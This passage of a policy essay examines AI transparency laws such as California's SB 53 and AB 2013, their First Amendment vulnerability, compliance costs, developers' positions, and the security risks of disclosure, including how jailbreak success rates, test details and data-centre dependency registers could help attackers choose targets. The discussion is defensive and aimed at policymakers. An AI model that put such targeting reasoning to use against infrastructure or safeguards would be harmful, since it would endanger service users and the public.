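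xAI, now called SpaceXAI, asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November 2026 to overturn the refusal. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no published decision as of 28 November. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains why the case matters beyond training data. If the court applied strict scrutiny, companies could use the same reasoning against SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. A ruling that AB 2013 was vague or took xAI's property would threaten those laws much less.

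California and its supporters want courts to apply the lenient test. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises a brief arguing that courts should be lenient with laws that increase the flow of accurate information about products. That seems right for most of AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose what they did rather than their opinions.

### What the climate ruling means for SB 53

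The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction on 9 November 2026, in a case about two Californian climate laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court let California require large companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions and those from the energy they buy. But it held that the state probably violated the First Amendment by requiring companies to report indirect emissions, from sources they don't own or control, and to publish reports on climate-related financial risk. Stempel's *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (2026) called the decision a partial victory for the business groups that had sued. FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026) reports that at the January hearing the judges tested the difference between standardized data and narrative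 that depends on a company's judgement.

SB 53 requires both kinds of disclosure. A model's release date, its languages and the extent to which outside evaluators took part in testing it are facts about a product. The results of completed tests are also factual if the developer reports the numbers. These requirements would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. The summary of catastrophic-risk assessments is more vulnerable because it closely resembles a report on climate-related financial risk. The safety framework is also more vulnerable because a developer has to explain where it sets its danger thresholds. A developer could also argue that experts disagree about whether AI poses catastrophic risks at all, as the makers of glyphosate products argued about whether glyphosate causes cancer.

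California would have good answers to a compelled-speech challenge. SB 53 doesn't make a company call its model dangerous, and it lets each developer set its own thresholds. Preventing mass deaths is also clearly a compelling state interest. Under strict scrutiny, California would have more difficulty showing that it couldn't achieve its aim while requiring less public speech, for example by having developers send the assessments to officials in confidence. A challenger would surely point out that SB 53 already does this for internal models.

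A federal statute would face the same objection, since the First Amendment binds Congress too. Legislators can reduce the risk by asking for numbers and events where possible. A statement such as "300 attempts, none successful, with filters on" is safer to require than an account of whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it is more informative. A list of hosts with notice periods and traffic shares would be mostly factual. A requirement to disclose details about subcontractors that the developer doesn't deal with might be the hardest to defend, because the developer would have to estimate those details, much as companies estimate their indirect emissions.

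### Smaller companies and overlapping laws

Compliance has a large fixed cost, because a company has to read the law, write a procedure and train its staff however many customers it has. A 2021 study led by Andrea Renda for the European Commission estimated that setting up a quality-management system for high-risk AI would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The setup cost would be 4 to 7 per cent of a year's revenue for a company with sales of €5 million, but less than 0.1 per cent for one with sales of €500 million.

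Estimates of the cost of frontier reporting are scarce, and none comes from companies' actual accounts. For *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?* (2025), Will Rinehart of AEI asked several language models to estimate the work required by an early version of New York's RAISE Act. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in later years. At $200 an hour, the highest figure is $562,000, or 0.11 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that now counts as large. The Commerce Department estimated that its abandoned 2024 reporting rule would take about 5,000 hours a year across all the companies covered, and it expected to cover no more than 15.

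These figures are rough, but the actual costs would have to be at least ten times higher to burden a company with $500 million in revenue. Testing, audits or a delayed launch may cost much more than paperwork. Leading developers already do much of the testing voluntarily, so only the extra work counts as a cost of the law.

Small companies have a stronger objection to AB 2013 than to SB 53 because AB 2013 has no revenue threshold. A start-up with a small model and one unusually good source of data may lose more by naming that source than a large company would by naming one of its thousands of sources.

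The burden of overlapping laws also varies by duty. One framework with a few additions should satisfy both California's law and New York's, and Charnock and colleagues designed their list of internal-use disclosures to serve those two laws and the EU Code. Incidents are more burdensome because, after a break-in, a company has to check the same facts against several definitions and deadlines. California can accept compliance with a federal rule only for incidents, so a federal law without pre-emption would leave developers with two sets of frameworks. The FRONTIER Act would also charge large developers fees to cover the cost of the federal registry.

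### Where the developers stand

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it, but said it would prefer a federal standard. The company had first published a safety framework in 2023, so the law required little new of it and would make its competitors publish one too. This fits the theory that companies with good news to report lose least from a disclosure mandate. It is a reason not to treat Anthropic's support as evidence that the law is easy for every developer to comply with, though it doesn't show that the support was insincere.

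OpenAI has changed its position the most. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU Code or a testing agreement with the federal government. After the Hugging Face attack it asked for a stronger SB 53, and in September 2026 it supported parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that the company had never before backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have funded Leading the Future, a political group that announced a campaign against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly.

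Meta called SB 53 a positive step after it became law but refused to sign the EU Code. xAI signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security, and said that other parts would harm innovation. Its lawsuit is consistent with that choice, since it challenges a law about training data and not SB 53. Developers have most strongly resisted requirements to disclose how they built a model, which is also the information that a rival could use most directly.

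## Security risks created by disclosure

Attackers, like competitors, can read a developer's public reports. A test report might help someone misuse a model, and a list of hosts might show a saboteur or thief what to target. If a regulator collects confidential reports, hackers could steal them from the regulator as well as from the developer. Each risk depends on how much the disclosure adds to what attackers already know. For example, if a planning permit already gives a data centre's address, repeating it in a report does little further harm.

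### What a test report gives away

Developers mostly describe dangerous abilities in general terms. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 lists the kinds of biological tests it ran, including expert red-teaming and long virology tasks. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model would give serious help with biological weapons, according to the card, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* reports that the later Fable 5 outperforms experts on "some highly complex biological tasks", but the post doesn't name them.

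Developers also summarise results by comparing models. Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.1 does substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all the hacking tests in its system card. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra handles difficult requests, some of them from red-teaming, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons are of little use to attackers, but they are also of little use to regulators, because "more safely" could mean that harmful answers fell from 20 per cent to 10, or from 2 per cent to 1.

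Government testers have published a more informative summary, which shows how much safeguards improved without describing the attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two unnamed models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first and more than seven hours for the second.

Publishing more detailed test results could help an attacker in two ways. Anyone with an account can ask a model about biology, but a novice can't easily tell which answers are right. Separate scores for each biological task would show the novice on which tasks to trust the model, so publishing them is more dangerous than publishing only an overall score. A description of a working jailbreak would save an attacker the trouble of finding one.

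Even a success rate published without other details can help an attacker estimate how many attempts an attack will take. At a rate of 3 per cent, it will take about 33 on average. At 0.01 per cent, it will take about 10,000, and the developer will probably have closed the attacker's account by then. Publishing a low rate may therefore discourage attacks, but publishing a high one may invite them, so a developer has good reason to withhold a high rate until it has fixed the problem.

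Outsiders can judge a test without most of the details that are dangerous to publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent model reports with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. It notes that publishing results lets outsiders examine the methods, and that several developers already share many details privately with bodies such as national AI safety institutes. The number of attempts, the tools the model had and the scores of human experts don't help anyone make a weapon, so security is a weak reason to omit them.

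### What happened when researchers published software flaws

Computer security specialists have argued for decades about whether to publish software flaws. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) that once a flaw was public, its vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

Publishing a security flaw also attracts attackers. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) searched records from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before publication, typically for 312 days. After publication, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Some people had already been attacked while the flaws were secret, but publication exposed many more who hadn't yet installed a fix.

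The usual compromise is to tell the vendor privately and publish later. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software from Google and other companies, normally gives vendors 90 days to release a fix.

This compromise suits some AI disclosures better than others. A developer that runs its own model can change a filter for every user at once, so it can often block a particular attack within days and then publish the result. It can't do this for copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. Shared infrastructure is also hard to fix. If a report shows that two services depend on the same building, moving one may take months or years. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming that publication helps defenders in AI as often as it does in software, partly because many misuses of AI have no quick fix.

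### Maps of data centres

In March 2026, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a site that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI and other American partners. The video included a map of the site's location, which wasn't publicly known. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the map was right, so Iran had evidently found the site without relying on legally required disclosure.

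Researchers can find many data centres too. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its staff found an Amazon data centre after reading only that the company had some in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish a large AI data centre from a warehouse. Air-quality permits often list the generators and their power capacity.

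Epoch estimates that its public database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. Its estimate for November 2025 was 15 per cent, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. But Epoch often can't tell who uses a site or how much of it they use, because the rental agreements are secret. The database also misses many smaller sites.

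A register of dependencies could help an attacker choose a target. Suppose a service runs at ten sites. One has 40 per cent of the capacity, the other nine share the rest equally, and peak demand is 80 per cent of the total. An attacker who disables one site at random has a one in ten chance of causing a shortage. With the register, the attacker could identify the largest site and disable it, leaving the service able to meet only 75 per cent of peak demand.

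Attackers can often identify the most important site from satellite images because it is the largest, which makes the register less useful to them. The register would reveal more about small but important sites, such as a building that handles log-ins for several AI services.

| Fact | What attackers can already find | What disclosure would add |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the main hosts | Most of them, from prospectuses and announcements | Very little |
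| Location and size of large sites | Many, from satellite images and permits | Little for a state, more for a lone attacker |
| Small but essential sites | Few | Targets that an attacker might otherwise overlook |
| Each site's share of a service's traffic | Almost nothing | A ranking of targets |
| Facilities that several services share | A few, such as the Memphis sites | Where one attack would do the most damage |
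| Where a developer keeps its weights and how it guards them | Very little | A guide for thieves |

The last row is the easiest to deal with, because a customer choosing a backup doesn't need to know how a developer guards its weights. Traffic shares and shared facilities are harder, because the facts that help a hospital choose a backup also help a saboteur. Leaving them out of a register would remove most of its benefit, so a legislature has to decide who may see them.

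### When hackers reach the regulator

From 23 to 26 January 2024, an intruder attacked a system run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises other organisations on computer security. The system held the security plans of American chemical plants. Plants had reported the types and quantities of dangerous chemicals they held, their alarms and barriers, and where they thought they were vulnerable.

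CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* reports that an intruder installed a program for running commands on an Ivanti remote-access device. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had gone beyond the device or copied any data. CISA had encrypted the files and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach.

The encryption appears to have worked, but CISA was still storing extremely sensitive files for a chemical security programme it could no longer enforce. Congress had let the programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023, six months before the intrusion. CISA was also slow to warn the plants. Its letter to them was dated 20 June, almost five months after the intrusion (CISA, 2024), although journalists had first reported the incident in March, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*.

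Murphy and Bleiberg (2025), in *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators’ emails for over a year*, reported that between May 2023 and early 2025, hackers had access to about 103 accounts and roughly 150,000 emails at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks. The OCC (2025) confirmed that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' finances.

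*Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg et al., 2025) reports that JPMorgan and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending information electronically to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) after hackers breached the regulator. Some banks learned the extent of the breach only from the press. Banks give the OCC assessments of their own vulnerabilities, and as of April 2025 the OCC had not told them whether the hackers had obtained any.

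The chemical plants' files were in an encrypted system, while the banks' information was in staff email. Even if an AI regulator received reports through an equally secure system, their contents could leak if its staff emailed extracts to each other.

Hackers also stole data from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body through which American state insurance regulators coordinate. SC Media's *NAIC confirms cyberattack after ShinyHunters claims 3.1TB data theft* (2026) reports that they exploited a flaw in Oracle software to compromise more than 100 organisations before Oracle released an emergency fix. The association described the stolen data as public financial reports, credit-rating data and technical files such as old logs. The hackers claimed to have personal information as well.

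The risk of a breach grows with the number of agencies that hold copies of a file. If each agency has a 3 per cent chance per year of losing the file to hackers, the chance that any given agency loses it within ten years is 26 per cent. If four agencies have copies and their breaches are independent, the chance that at least one loses it in that time is 70 per cent. The Oracle case shows that breaches aren't always independent, because one flaw can expose many organisations at once. This makes the chance of at least one loss somewhat lower than 70 per cent, but makes it more likely that several agencies will lose their copies together. Four agencies is a realistic number, since a developer may soon be sending similar reports to California, New York, Illinois and Brussels.

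Hackers could steal most of this information from the developers as well as from a regulator. But the regulator's combined records would also show which facilities competing services share, which no single developer's records would show.

Some proposals would create even more sensitive collections of information. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, compares four ways to improve developers' security. The strictest would require developers of high-risk models to submit security plans to a new body in the Commerce Department, which could inspect the developers and try to break into their systems. RAND rates this option highest for security. The plans would closely resemble the ones the chemical plants filed, so the new body would need to protect them at least as well as CISA did and delete them when it no longer needed them.

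### Protections and their limits

Regulators can give different readers different amounts of detail. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a scheme in which only governments would receive the cloud providers and data-centre locations that a developer used for training, and the known vulnerabilities in its hardware and software. Governments, independent experts and other developers would all see red-team results, incidents and safeguards, but developers would receive this information only if they contributed reports of their own.

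The paper acknowledges that the categories overlap. For example, a new way of controlling a model's behaviour is both a commercially valuable technique and a safety measure that other developers should know about. The paper suggests removing developers' names from some reports, but readers may recognise a developer from its tests, especially because there are so few large developers. Each additional recipient also increases the risk of a leak.

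A developer could vet each person who wants to read the detailed results of its biological tests. Anthropic already plans to give professional biologists "trusted access" to abilities that it restricts for other users, and it could show them detailed test results on similar terms.

Delaying publication does little to protect infrastructure, because data centres do not move and a lease may last for years. A report on a shared building could be as useful to an attacker after 90 days as it would have been on the first day.

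Aggregated figures are safe only if they cover enough companies. If a regulator publishes the total capacity that two developers rent in one state, each can subtract its own share and learn the other's. Statistical agencies therefore often withhold totals that cover fewer than three firms. In AI, that rule would block many of the most useful totals, such as how much of the market depends on a particular region.

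Charnock and colleagues recommend filing through the encrypted transfer and document systems that auditors already use. Developers could also keep the most sensitive documents on their premises and have officials read them there. The OCC's on-site examiners kept their access to bank information after the breach. But officials can't easily find hosts that several developers share if each developer keeps its list on its own premises.

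A regulator could reduce this risk by splitting the register. One system would give each site a code and record which services use it, while a separate system would hold the addresses. Officials could then see that two services both depend on site 14 without looking up where it is, and a thief would have to break into both systems to match services to addresses. However, anyone who saw the first system's records and already knew that Claude and Grok share the Memphis sites could work out those sites' codes.

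The United States also legally protects infrastructure information that companies volunteer. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 created the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme, which CISA now runs. Information that qualifies is exempt from federal and state public-records laws. If a company submitted it in good faith, nobody can use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. An official who knowingly discloses it without authority can go to prison for up to a year.

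The legal protection is a poor fit for a mandatory register because it covers only information that the government didn't compel. It also limits how regulators can use that information. If a protected submission showed that a developer had no backup site, officials generally couldn't use it to require one without the developer's consent, though the government could still obtain the same fact independently. A legislature could write similar rules against public release without limiting regulators. But secrecy rules that bind officials and litigants don't stop hackers. The chemical plants' files had their own legal protection, which didn't deter the intruder.

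### Who secrecy keeps uninformed

These protections also keep information from people who could use it well. A hospital can't tell whether its backup shares a building with its main service, and a health regulator may not know what a banking regulator has learned about the same developer. Researchers can't look for mistakes in a test they can't read. This matters because outside testers have repeatedly found safeguard weaknesses that the developers had missed.

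Secrecy may also be least effective against the most dangerous attackers. Iran had a map of Stargate UAE when the public did not. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a model that tracks data centres partly by satellite. A foreign state can use its own satellites and spies, and an investor can buy commercial research, but a small clinic can do neither. Epoch AI created its free database partly to help the public and policymakers understand facilities whose true capacity had been unclear, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

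Cryptographers have long designed systems to stay secure even if an attacker knows everything except the key. Data-centre owners can't go that far, but they can choose defences that still work when an attacker knows the address. The Straits Times reports that the UAE's planners, for example, are likely to spread most of the project across several sites and are considering air defences and underground buildings. Spare capacity elsewhere would also protect an AI service's customers, whether or not an attacker had read the register.

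Regulators could encourage developers to repair weaknesses by putting an end date on secrecy. A developer that withheld a weakness on security grounds would tell officials what would make it safe to publish, such as a repaired filter or a tested second site, and when it expected that to be ready. If the date passed without a repair, officials could ask why and warn customers who depended on the service.
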